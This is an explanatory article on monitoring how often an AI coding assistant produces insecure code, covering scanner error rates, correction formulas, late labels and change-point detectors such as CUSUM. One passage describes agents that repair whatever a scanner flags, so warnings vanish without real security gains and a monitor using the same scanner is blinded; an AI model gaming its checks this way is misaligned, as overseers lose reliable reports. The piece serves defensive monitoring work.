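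Some of the models are old. Schreiber and Tippe's files date from nearly three years ago. Blain and Noiseux tested seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but left out the most capable models because of cost. Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) note in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* that the first well-known test of Copilot found over 40% of its suggestions vulnerable, while a later replication found about 27%.

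Measured rates for 2026 models still range from 12.9% to 67%. The 12.9% rate corresponds to about 31 insecure sessions out of 240, and 30 of them came from six tasks on which Claude Code wrote insecure code in all five attempts. It almost never did so on the other 42 tasks. The rate in live traffic would therefore depend mostly on how often users ask for things like those six tasks. An operator can't use a rate from any of these studies as a baseline and has to measure one on the assistant's own work.

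### From the true rate to the observed rate

A scanner's sensitivity is the share of insecure outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of secure outputs that it passes. Together with the true rate, they determine the share of outputs that the scanner flags:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

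If a scanner has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 2% of the assistant's outputs are insecure, then out of 1,000 outputs the scanner correctly flags 16 of the 20 insecure ones and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 secure ones. The observed rate is 6.5%, and three quarters of the flags are false. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the scanner flags 32 of the 40 insecure outputs and 48 of the 960 secure ones, so the observed rate rises to 8.0%. This is an increase of less than a quarter, which takes longer to detect than a doubling would.

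Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives a simple rule:

$$\text{observed change} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true change}$$

In the example the factor is 0.75, so a true rise of 2 percentage points is measured as a rise of 1.5 points. A perfect scanner has a factor of 1, and one that flags outputs at random has a factor of 0.

The measured accuracy of static analysis on generated code is much lower than in the example. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers labelled 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o and found that 39% contained the weakness in question. Lunghi and colleagues compared the flags of Semgrep and Bandit, another static analysis tool, with independent verdicts on working programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The verdicts came from security tests (SecEvalPlus), exploits (BaxBench) and a language-model judge (RiskyPy). Neither paper gives specificity,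 but it can be calculated from the other figures in each.

| Scanner | Code | Sensitivity | Specificity | A true rise of 10 points appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | GPT-4o samples | 34% | 89% | +2.3 points |
| Semgrep | GPT-4o samples | 54% | 68% | +2.2 points |
| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus | 4% | 98% | +0.2 points |
| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek on BaxBench | 32% | 64% | −0.3 points |
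| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek on RiskyPy | 94% | 14% | +0.8 points |

A plausible total can be misleading. Semgrep flagged 40% of the GPT-4o samples, almost exactly the true share, but only because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out. On DeepSeek's code, the flags carried almost no information. SecEvalPlus and RiskyPy are extreme cases, because SecEvalPlus contains many weaknesses without a recognisable pattern and RiskyPy consists of tasks whose solutions had already set off the scanners. But an operator doesn't know in advance which of the two live traffic resembles.

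Scanners looked more accurate in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), where an expert confirmed 82% of CodeQL's flags and 74% of Semgrep's. But the expert looked only at flagged code, so these figures leave out everything the scanners missed. Language-model judges may do better than static analysis, but the evidence is thin. Lunghi and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.1, gave the same verdict as the two engineers on 28 of the 33 programs where the engineers agreed with each other. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), language models raised more false alarms than CodeQL, although that study did not focus on generated code.

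### Correcting the count

Someone who knows a scanner's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the observed rate to the true one:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the first scanner, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 2%, the true rate. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

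When a scanner is weak, small errors in its estimated accuracy can change the corrected rate a lot. If CodeQL was as accurate on Schreiber and Tippe's files as on the GPT-4o samples, their measured rate of 12.1% corresponds to a true rate of about 6%. If its specificity was two percentage points higher, the true rate was about 13%. Estimating specificity that precisely would take thousands of hand-labelled outputs.

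A monitor doesn't need the true rate if the scanner keeps making the same errors at the same rates and its factor is above zero, because a rise in the observed rate then means a rise in the true one. But the errors can change whenever the assistant does. On the same RiskyPy tasks, the judge rated 58% of the working programs from Qwen2.5-72B insecure, compared with 46% of those from DeepSeek. The static analysis tools flagged 77% of Qwen's programs and 90% of DeepSeek's. A company that switched from Qwen to DeepSeek would have received safer code while its monitor showed a jump of 13 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same problem with the correction formula, since applying one estimate of a judge's accuracy to two models can distort the comparison between them.

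This makes some apparent declines in security hard to interpret. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave Claude models 26 programming prompts and scanned their first drafts with CodeQL and Bandit. The tools flagged 53% of the drafts from Sonnet 4.6 and 65% of those from its successor, Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 may have written less secure code, or it may have written code that the tools flag more readily. To find out, people would have to label a sample of drafts from each model.

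A harness can also hide a decline in code security by running the same scanner as the monitor. Many agents check their code before they finish, and if an agent repairs whatever Semgrep flags, a monitor based on Semgrep will have little to count. In all 12 comparisons that Lunghi and colleagues made on RiskyPy, using scanner warnings to revise the model's code produced significantly more working programs without warnings, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. The monitor should therefore use a different scanner from the one in the harness.

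### Labels that arrive late

Developers, researchers or attackers find some flaws only months later. Labels from these discoveries are valuable because they concern code in real use, but they make recent outputs look more secure than they are, since people have had less time to find the flaws.

Suppose a constant 4% of an assistant's outputs are insecure, and people discover a quarter of the flaws within one month and half within three. Outputs from three months ago then appear 2% insecure and outputs from one month ago 1%, so a chart of these figures shows an improvement that didn't happen. If the true rate had doubled to 8% for the newer outputs, they would also appear 2% insecure, and the chart would be flat.

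The operator can avoid this by comparing outputs at the same age, for instance by counting only flaws found within 30 days of the output. The doubling then appears as a rise from 1% to 2%, but at least a month after it happened. For a quick alarm, the operator still needs a scanner that gives results immediately. When a flaw turns up later, the operator can help check the scanner by looking up whether it flagged that output at the time.

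Even when the code being compared is the same age, people may find more flaws because they have become better at looking. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that code that withstands attack today may not withstand the models of a year from now, but it does not measure how quickly this happens. If it is right, people searching for flaws will find more whenever they get a much stronger model, even if the assistant's code stays the same.

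### Scanner updates

Scanners also change, since new releases can add rules, remove them or change what they match. Schreiber and Tippe used CodeQL 2.16.3, while Blain and Noiseux used 2.25.1. Morkonda and colleagues looked for twelve types of weakness and found that CodeQL had no rules for three of them. If a later release added those rules, the count could jump on the day of the update even if the assistant's code had not changed.

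Suppose an update to the scanner in the worked example slightly lowers its specificity, from 95% to 93.5%. The true rate stays at 2%, but the observed rate rises from 6.5% to 8.0%, just as it did when the true rate doubled. The two cases look the same in the stream of zeros and ones.

Lunghi and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing a copy of Semgrep's 225 rules for the whole study. A long-running monitor can do the same for a while, but it will miss newly recognised weaknesses. When the operator does update, the old and new versions should both scan the same recent outputs. Any difference in the count then comes from the scanner, and the operator can set a new baseline from the new version's results. This requires stored outputs, which a provider does not have for customers who opted out of data retention.

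Language-model judges are harder to keep unchanged. Livshits cites other researchers' warning that companies often update closed models without documenting the changes. An operator can run an open-weight judge, or send the judge the same set of labelled programs every day. If its verdicts on them change, the judge has changed. This check is particularly important when the assistant and the judge use the same model, because one update then changes both. If the new version writes more flaws of a kind that it also fails to recognise, the observed rate may not rise.

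## How does a change-point detector work on a stream of pass-or-fail results?

A scanner reduces each of the assistant's outputs to a zero or a one, and after each new result a detector tests whether the rate of insecure code has risen. The three-in-ten rule used only the last ten results, which is too few when insecure outputs are rare. Even at a rate of 4%, ten outputs contain three or more insecure ones less than 1% of the time. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", can use hundreds of past results while storing only one number and doing one addition per output.

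### The evidence in one output

Suppose an assistant's baseline rate of insecure outputs is $p_0 = 0.02$, and the operator wants to catch a doubling to $p_1 = 0.04$. An insecure output is twice as likely at the higher rate as at the baseline (0.04/0.02), while a secure output is about 0.98 times as likely (0.96/0.98). These numbers are called likelihood ratios.

If the outputs are independent, the ratio for a series of them is the product of the single ratios. Three insecure and ten secure outputs give $2^3 \times 0.98^{10}$, or about 6.5, so this series is 6.5 times as likely at a rate of 4% as at 2%. Adding is easier than multiplying, so CUSUM uses natural logarithms. Each output then contributes a step $w$:

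$$w = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} = +0.693 & \text{if the output is insecure} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = -0.0206 & \text{if it is secure} \end{cases}$$

About 34 secure outputs lower the sum as much as one insecure output raises it. The sum therefore tends to rise when more than about 2.9% of outputs are insecure, and to fall when fewer are. It falls by an average of 6.3 per thousand outputs at the baseline and rises by an average of 7.9 at 4%.

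These steps assume a perfect scanner. With a real one, the operator has to use the rates at which the scanner flags outputs. For the imperfect scanner in the previous section's example, those rates were 6.5% and 8.0%, so a flagged output adds only 0.208.

### Why the sum never falls below zero

A plain running sum would make a poor detector. After 10,000 normal outputs it would stand at about −63, and if the rate then doubled, it would need some 8,000 more outputs just to climb back to zero. CUSUM avoids this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative:

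$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + w_n), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains this rule in two equivalent ways. In the first, $S_n$ is the height of the plain sum above its lowest point so far, so it shows when a falling sum has started to rise. In the second, $S_n$ is the most evidence for a change found by trying every possible starting point.

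The idea developed over three decades. Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor the quality of telephone equipment. He judged each sample on its own. In *Methods of Deferred Sentencing in Testing the Fraction Defective*, Anscombe, Godwin and Plackett (1947) studied inspection schemes that treated several defective articles close together as a sign that quality had fallen. Also in the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the same steps as CUSUM but has two thresholds. The test ends in favour of the higher rate if the sum reaches the upper threshold, and in favour of the baseline if it reaches the lower one.

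Wald's test suits a batch of goods that an inspector must accept or reject. A monitor must keep running even when the evidence favours the baseline, because the rate may still change later. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, which in effect starts a new test each time the evidence favours the baseline. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use and performed well, and that others later proved it optimal in a precise sense.

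In the example, $h = 6.46$, which limits false alarms to about one in 100,000 outputs. Ten insecure outputs add 6.93 to the total, so they raise an alarm if at most 22 secure outputs come between them. If they are further apart, an alarm takes more than ten. When the total reaches 6.46, some recent stretch of outputs is about 640 times as likely at 4% as at 2%. The odds of a real change are not 640 to one, because CUSUM selects the stretch that most favors 4% out of a great many.

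*A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* uses a simpler form that gives the same alarms. Each failure adds $1-k$ to the sum and each pass subtracts $k$, where $k$ is the failure rate at which the sum stays level on average. Here $k$ is 0.0289, so an insecure output adds 0.971, a secure one subtracts 0.029, and the alarm is raised when the sum reaches 9.05.

### A stream worked by hand

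Suppose a server fault raises the true rate of insecure outputs from 2% to 10% after output 120. The table lists every insecure output in an invented stream, with the sum just before and after each one.

| Insecure output | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 81 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 135 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 151 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| 158 | 1.52 | 2.22 |
| 163 | 2.13 | 2.83 |
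| 180 | 2.50 | 3.19 |
| 188 | 3.05 | 3.74 |
| 197 | 3.57 | 4.27 |
| 214 | 3.94 | 4.63 |
| 219 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| 231 | 5.01 | 5.71 |
| 238 | 5.58 | 6.28 |
| 242 | 6.21 | 6.91 |

The first insecure output lifts the sum to 0.69, and the 34 secure outputs that follow bring it back to zero at output 57. The same happens after output 81. From output 128 on, the insecure outputs come too quickly for the sum to return to zero. For example, the six secure outputs between outputs 128 and 135 subtract 0.12 from the sum, and output 135, which is insecure, adds 0.69. At output 242 the sum passes the threshold of 6.46 and the detector raises an alarm, with a detection delay of 122 outputs.

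The true rate after the change was 10%, although the operator had designed the detector for 4%. CUSUM will usually catch any rise to well above the break-even rate of 2.9%, and it will catch larger rises sooner. If the rate rose from 2% to only 2.5%, the sum would still tend to fall, so the detector would rarely detect the change.

After an alarm, the operator looks for the cause, repairs it and restarts the sum. Saccucci and colleagues recommend restarting at half the threshold instead of at zero. The next alarm comes much sooner if the repair failed, and the sum soon falls back to zero if it worked. This head start adds few false alarms. In their example, with a baseline of 1%, starting at just under a fifth of the threshold shortened the average run length from 29,249 items to 29,149.

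### When the rise began

An operator who knows when the rise began can check which model version, system prompt or server change went out at that time. Page suggested estimating the start as the last moment the sum was zero, since the evidence for a rise has built up since then. In the invented stream, this is output 127, seven outputs after the true change.

When the new rate is far from the one the operator designed for, the last zero of the CUSUM can be a less accurate estimate of when the rise began than the maximum likelihood estimate. The maximum likelihood estimate is the starting time that makes the data most likely, when each possible time is paired with the new rate that best fits the items since then. Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, compared the two on simulated batches of 50 items whose defect rate rose from 10% after batch 100,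 with a CUSUM designed for a rise to 13%. When the rate rose to 13%, the last zero was typically off by about 8 batches and the maximum likelihood estimate by 15. When it rose to 20%, the last zero was typically off by about 5 batches and the maximum likelihood estimate by 2.

Emura and Ho also analysed 54 batches of 50 beads from a jewellery maker. The number of defective beads per batch rose gradually towards the end but never exceeded nine. A Shewhart chart with its limit just above ten raised no alarm, but a CUSUM raised one at batch 53. The CUSUM was last at zero at batch 43, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the last good batch was 50. Emura and Ho combined the two estimates, using a method that gives more weight to the last zero when the new rate seems close to the design rate, and got batch 49, with a 95% interval from 41 to 53. They calculated the baseline of 8.5% from all 54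 batches, including the bad ones at the end. Without the last four, the baseline would have been 7.9% and the chart would have been more sensitive.

Small rises are hard to date by any of these methods. In the simulations, Emura and Ho's 95% intervals contained the true change point only 63% of the time when the rate rose to 13%, but about 95% of the time when it rose to 17% or more. Estimates of the new rate were also too high after small rises, averaging 15% when the true rate was 11%. One likely reason is that a small rise tends to set off the alarm during a stretch with unusually many failures.

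Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, offer a more general method that works with any detector. For every moment up to the alarm, it tests whether the data are compatible with a change at that moment, and keeps the moments that pass. The resulting set has a guaranteed chance, such as 95%, of containing the true change point, but only if the alarm is real. Saha and Ramdas prove that no such method can avoid this condition for detectors like CUSUM, which sooner or later raise a false alarm. After a false alarm the true change is still to come, so no set of past moments can contain it. The operator therefore has to judge separately whether anything has changed, for example by having people review a sample of recent code.

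The simplest version of their method requires a known baseline, which here is the assistant's normal rate of insecure code. A follow-up, *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026), removes this requirement, which would help an operator who has only a rough idea of that rate.

### Charts that use more or less of the past

A Shewhart chart for pass-or-fail results, often called a p-chart, shows the proportion of failures in each period, such as a day. It raises an alarm when one period's proportion crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations from the baseline, and does not use results from earlier periods. With 100 outputs a day and a baseline of 2%, the limit is 6.2%, so seven insecure outputs in a day raise an alarm. An assistant whose rate stays at 2% would cause a false alarm about once every 25,000 outputs. Requiring eight insecure outputs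 reduces this to about once every 107,000, close to the rate for the CUSUM in the example.

The second day of the invented stream contains exactly eight insecure outputs, so the p-chart would raise an alarm at output 200, which is 42 outputs before CUSUM. The p-chart is faster here because the rate rose fivefold, while this CUSUM was designed to detect a doubling. After a doubling, a day with eight or more insecure outputs comes only about once in 21 days, so the p-chart would need about 2,100 outputs on average to raise an alarm, whereas CUSUM would need fewer than 1,000. Four insecure outputs every day would never set off the p-chart, but if they were evenly spaced, CUSUM would raise an alarm on the eighth day.

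Users of p-charts often add rules about runs, such as raising an alarm after eight periods in a row above the baseline. This rule would also catch the steady four a day on the eighth day. Such rules help the chart detect smaller rises, but each one adds some false alarms.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) uses all past outputs but gives less weight to older ones. After each output, it moves a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the new result $x_n$, which is 1 or 0:

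$$E_n = \lambda x_n + (1-\lambda) E_{n-1}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the newest output has a weight of 1%, the one 50 outputs earlier 0.6%, and the one 100 outputs earlier 0.4%. A larger $\lambda$ makes the average react faster but also makes it more erratic. The average is easy to interpret because it estimates the current rate. In the invented stream, an EWMA that starts at 2% has reached 8.6% by output 242, not far below the true 10%. However, a run of secure outputs can pull the average below the baseline, and a later rise must then bring it back up first. For example, 200 secure outputs in a row would lower it from 2% to 0.3%. CUSUM avoids this problem because its sum can't fall below zero.

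Albert Shiryaev in 1961 and S. W. Roberts in 1966 introduced another method, now known as the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. CUSUM uses the evidence for the single most likely starting point, while this procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points:

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1}) \times L_n, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

Here $L_n$ is the likelihood ratio of the newest output. In the example, it is 2 for an insecure output and about 0.98 for a secure one. The 1 stands for the possibility that the change began with this output. During a long run of secure outputs, $R_n$ settles near 48, and an alarm requires a far higher value.

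The two methods perform similarly. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) compared them on measurements from a bell curve, with both set to one false alarm per 10,000 observations. When the average shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation at the start of monitoring, CUSUM took 605 observations to detect it and Shiryaev-Roberts took 684. When the same shift came after a long period of monitoring, CUSUM took 531 and Shiryaev-Roberts took 516. For a shift of one standard deviation, the two differed by less than one observation. A rise in the rate of insecure outputs from 2% to 4% is a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations of a single output, which is close to the smaller shift tested. If the results carry over to pass-or-fail data, an operator who has already monitored the assistant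 for some time would gain very little by switching to Shiryaev-Roberts.

### How quickly the charts detect a rise

Charts can be compared fairly only if they raise false alarms equally often, because lowering the threshold makes any chart detect changes faster. The starting value also affects the comparison. Saccucci and colleagues explain that some researchers judged one version of CUSUM better than another, mathematically equivalent version because they had unknowingly given the first a head start.

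Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, compared charts for outcomes such as whether a patient dies after an operation. They aimed for one false alarm per 10,000 cases, but at a baseline rate of 1% all the charts gave one per 14,400. The p-chart included rules about runs, the EWMA used $\lambda = 0.01$, and the CUSUM was designed to detect roughly a doubling of a low rate. The table shows how many cases each chart needed, on average, to detect a rise.

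| Baseline | New rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 |
| 1% | 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 |
| 10% | 15% | 400 | 400 | 330 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 170 | 70 |
| 50% | 65% | 200 | 250 | 110 |
| 50% | 75% | 100 | 160 | 50 |

CUSUM was fastest every time. It needed a little over half as many cases as the p-chart to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, and the EWMA was nearly as quick as CUSUM. The cases were patients, but the figures depend only on the rates and the settings, so they would also apply to an assistant's outputs if those were independent.

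Neuburger and colleagues conclude that the p-chart performs well for rises of more than ten percentage points. It took twice as long as CUSUM to detect a rise from 50% to 75%, but the difference was only 50 cases, which a busy assistant may produce in minutes. An operator who has plenty of outputs and cares only about large jumps therefore loses little by using the simpler p-chart. The choice of chart matters more to a company with a few dozen outputs a day, or to anyone who wants to catch a small rise from a low baseline.

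The length of the period also has a large effect on a p-chart. With a baseline of 1% and the usual limits, a chart with periods of 30 cases detected a rise to 3% after 150 cases, but raised a false alarm every 840 cases. With periods of 500 cases, the chart took 1,000 cases to detect the rise, but raised a false alarm only every 48,500. A company that switches from weekly to daily figures without changing the limits may therefore get more false alarms than it expects.

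The advantage of CUSUM over the EWMA is less certain. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated a rise in the rate of unnecessary bone scans. The EWMA detected the rise fastest, in 5.5 quarters on average, compared with 6.7 for CUSUM and 23 for the p-chart. Whether the EWMA or CUSUM is faster probably depends on the size of the rise and the settings of each chart.

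Neuburger and colleagues point out that CUSUM is also the hardest of these charts to interpret. A CUSUM value of 5.2 means little to a manager, while an EWMA of 8% is clear at once. An operator could use CUSUM to raise the alarm and an EWMA to show people the current rate.

All the figures in the table assume a known, constant baseline, and CUSUM can be very sensitive to an error in it. If the assistant's true baseline were 3% instead of 2%, it would be just above the break-even rate of 2.9%, so the sum would tend to rise even though nothing had changed. The detector in the example would then raise a false alarm every few thousand outputs instead of every 100,000.

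## How fast can a change be caught for a given number of false alarms?

The CUSUM in the running example raises a false alarm about once every 100,000 outputs while the assistant's rate stays at 2%. This figure is its average run length (ARL), the average number of outputs until an alarm when nothing has changed. An assistant that produces 1,000 outputs a day would have a false alarm about every 100 days. Between 1971 and 1986, statisticians worked out how soon any rule with this ARL could catch a doubling to 4%, under assumptions that a real assistant only partly meets.

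### The fastest possible rule

The delay depends on when the change comes, and no rule is fastest for every moment. Consider a rule that raises an alarm at output 100,000 whatever the data show. Its ARL is exactly 100,000. It catches a change at output 99,999 almost at once, but a change at the very start goes unnoticed for the whole 100,000 outputs. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe how the statistician Gary Lorden got round this in 1971 by judging each rule on its worst case:

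$$\text{worst-case delay} = \sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(T-\nu)^+ \mid X_1, \ldots, X_\nu\big]$$

Here $\nu$ is the last output before the change, $T$ is the output at which the alarm comes, and $X_1, \ldots, X_\nu$ are the results up to the change. The formula gives the average delay for the history and change point that make it longest. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero, because a sum already above zero can only reach the threshold sooner. Its worst-case delay is therefore the average delay when the rate changes at the first output. This is why CUSUM was slower in the comparison by Moustakides and colleagues when the shift came at the start of monitoring.

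Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best possible one as the ARL grows. The proof begins with a test that can only signal a higher rate, and does so wrongly with probability at most $\alpha$. A monitor starts a new copy of this test at every output and raises an alarm when any copy signals. Lorden showed that this monitor has an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$ and is on average no slower than a single test started right at the change. If each copy is a one-sided version of Wald's test, the monitor is CUSUM.

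George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at any given ARL, not just in the limit. The theorem assumes that outputs are independent and that the operator knows both the baseline rate and the new rate.

Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure somewhat pessimistic. It suits an adversary who sees the same outputs as the monitor and chooses the worst moment to act, but the timing of a server fault doesn't depend on those outputs. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure that still takes the worst change point but averages over the histories before it. Some versions of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure are very slightly better than CUSUM by that measure, but for a high ARL all these procedures have nearly the same delay.

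### Information per output

How short the best delay is depends on how clearly each output points to the new rate. Information per output is the average evidence that one output gives for the changed rate over the baseline, which is the same as CUSUM's average step after the change. Its general name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For pass-or-fail results it is

$$I_1 = p_1\, w_{\text{insecure}} + (1-p_1)\, w_{\text{secure}}$$

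where $w_{\text{insecure}}$ and $w_{\text{secure}}$ are the steps that CUSUM adds for an insecure and a secure output. With $p_0 = 0.02$ and $p_1 = 0.04$, the steps are +0.693 and −0.0206, and this gives $0.04 \times 0.693 - 0.96 \times 0.0206 = 0.0079$. Before the change, the sum falls by an average of $I_0$ per output, which is 0.0063 for these rates.

Lorden's result leads to a simple law for a high ARL:

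$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{I_1}$$

For an ARL of 100,000, the rule needs about $\ln(100{,}000) = 11.5$ units of evidence, and each output supplies 0.0079 units, so the delay is about 1,450 outputs. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only $\ln(10)/0.0079$, or about 290 outputs.

Larger changes give more information per output. A rise from 2% to 10% supplies 0.084, over ten times as much as the doubling. At an ARL of 100,000, a CUSUM designed for 10% would catch this rise in about 90 outputs, and the one designed for 4% would take about 125, so the operator doesn't have to guess the new rate exactly to benefit. Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe a rule, again Lorden's, that estimates the new rate as outputs arrive. For a high ARL it follows the law above whatever the new rate is, but it has to store past outputs.

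### A doubling from 2% to 4%

The first-order law is exact only in the limit, and at a realistic ARL it can be far off. Two sharper formulas come from treating the sum as a continuous path that hits the threshold $h$ exactly:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{I_0}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{I_1}$$

Setting the ARL to 100,000 in the left-hand formula gives $h = 6.46$, the threshold in the running example. The right-hand formula then gives a delay of $5.47/0.0079$, or about 690 outputs, less than half the delay that the first-order law predicts.

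| ARL | Threshold | Delay by the first-order law | Delay by the sharper formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.23 | 1,160 | 410 |
| 100,000 | 6.46 | 1,450 | 690 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.76 | 1,740 | 980 |
| 10,000,000 | 11.06 | 2,030 | 1,270 |

The gap stays at roughly 760 outputs however high the ARL is, so the law's relative error shrinks toward zero as the ARL rises, but extremely slowly. The law's estimate would still be 10% too high at an ARL of about $10^{29}$.

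The gap arises because the law assumes a threshold of 11.5 when 6.46 is enough. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the ARL by splitting the monitor's run into attempts, each starting with the sum at zero and ending when the sum returns to zero or reaches the threshold. The ARL is the average length of an attempt divided by the probability that it reaches the threshold. In the example, an insecure output lifts the sum off zero about once every 160 outputs at the baseline rate, and about one such climb in 640 reaches 6.46. Multiplying the two gives an ARL of roughly 100,000 outputs. The first-order law uses a cruder bound, that the ARL is at least $e^h$, which is only about 640 at $h = 6.46$.

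Both sharper formulas leave out overshoot, the amount by which the sum jumps past the threshold. An insecure output adds 0.69, so the sum is usually well above 6.46 at the alarm, and fewer climbs reach the threshold than the formula predicts. With overshoot included, the ARL is nearer 130,000 and the delay nearer 730. If the operator lowers the threshold to bring the ARL back to 100,000, the delay returns to about 700. Individual delays vary widely, and 300 or 1,300 outputs would not be unusual.

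These calculations assume a scanner that makes no mistakes. A real scanner's mistakes reduce the information per output, so detection takes longer. The table repeats the calculation for the imperfect scanner from the earlier example, and for CodeQL with the accuracy that Firouzi and Ghafari's labels imply.

| Scanner | Share flagged before and after the doubling | Information per output | Delay at an ARL of 100,000 |
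|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.0% and 4.0% | 0.0079 | 690 |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 6.5% and 8.0% | 0.0017 | 2,400 |
| CodeQL (sensitivity 34%, specificity 89%) | 11.5% and 11.9% | 0.0001 | 16,500 |

With CodeQL, the alarm takes about 16,500 outputs, which a large provider may produce in minutes. A company with 50 outputs a day would wait eleven months, or two weeks with a perfect scanner. A better scanner would shorten that wait far more than a better detector, since CUSUM is already optimal by Lorden's measure.

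### What the average hides

When CUSUM has a high threshold, the waiting time until a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the first false alarm often comes well before the ARL. With an ARL of 100,000 outputs, about 63% of first false alarms come before output 100,000, half before output 69,000, and one in ten before output 10,500. A few very long runs pull the average up. A false alarm in the second week of a monitor with a 100-day ARL therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the operator set it up wrongly.

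Other rules can distribute false alarms even less evenly. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) describes a rule that raises an alarm at the first observation if a coin lands heads and at the seventh if it lands tails. The ARL is four, but half of all runs begin with a false alarm.

A milder version of that problem affects real charts. After a repair, a CUSUM can be restarted at half its threshold, a head start that Lucas and Crosier introduced in 1982. This hardly changes the ARL, but it makes an early false alarm more likely. In the running example, the sum normally takes about 500 outputs to fall back to zero, and it has about a 4% chance of reaching the threshold first. Without the head start, the chance of a false alarm in the next 500 outputs is about 0.5%. The extra risk is reasonable just after a repair, when the operator has grounds for suspicion.

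Ramdas also calculates the benefit and drawback of a fast start in an example where measurements follow a bell curve and every chart has an ARL of 100. One chart has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation and a stricter limit afterwards to compensate. It catches a shift of one standard deviation at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for a chart with a constant limit. But its worst-case delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for the constant limit.

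### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor that works as designed can produce mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose false alarms come every 100 days and the assistant gets worse every 500 days. If the monitor catches the change, the operator gets five false alarms and one real one over 500 days, so only one alarm in six is real. After a few fruitless investigations, engineers may well stop taking the alarms seriously, and then detecting a change quickly doesn't help.

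Under the first-order law, delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so a team can make false alarms much rarer by accepting a little more delay. At 1,000 outputs a day, raising the ARL from 100,000 to a million outputs adds about 290 outputs, or seven hours, to the delay. False alarms then come every 1,000 days on average, and two alarms in three are real. Another tenfold increase would add another seven hours and bring the share of real alarms to about 95%. It therefore makes little sense for a busy assistant to accept frequent false alarms in exchange for a faster reaction. The choice is harder for a company with 50 outputs a day, because 290 outputs take it almost six days.

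### When the baseline is wrong

This remedy works only if the operator knows the baseline. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses a formula for a CUSUM whose steps don't match the data. Let $Y$ be one step, and find the positive number $\omega$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\omega Y}\big] = 1$$

where the average is over outputs at the true baseline. The ARL then grows like $e^{\omega h}$ instead of $e^h$. If the assumed baseline is right, $\omega$ is 1. If the operator assumes 2% and the true baseline is 2.5%, $\omega$ is only 0.41, so a threshold of 6.46 gives about as much protection as one of 2.6 should. The ARL falls from 100,000 to roughly 9,000. At 1,000 outputs a day, false alarms come every nine days, and if real changes still come every 500 days, fewer than one alarm in fifty is real.

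Raising the threshold now helps much less. The threshold that should give an ARL of a million gives only about 27,000.

Overestimating the baseline makes the monitor slow. If the true baseline is 1.5%, a doubling takes the rate to 3%, barely above the 2.9% at which the sum starts to rise. The detector in the example would need about 2,300 outputs to catch the doubling, whereas one designed for the right baseline would need just under 900.

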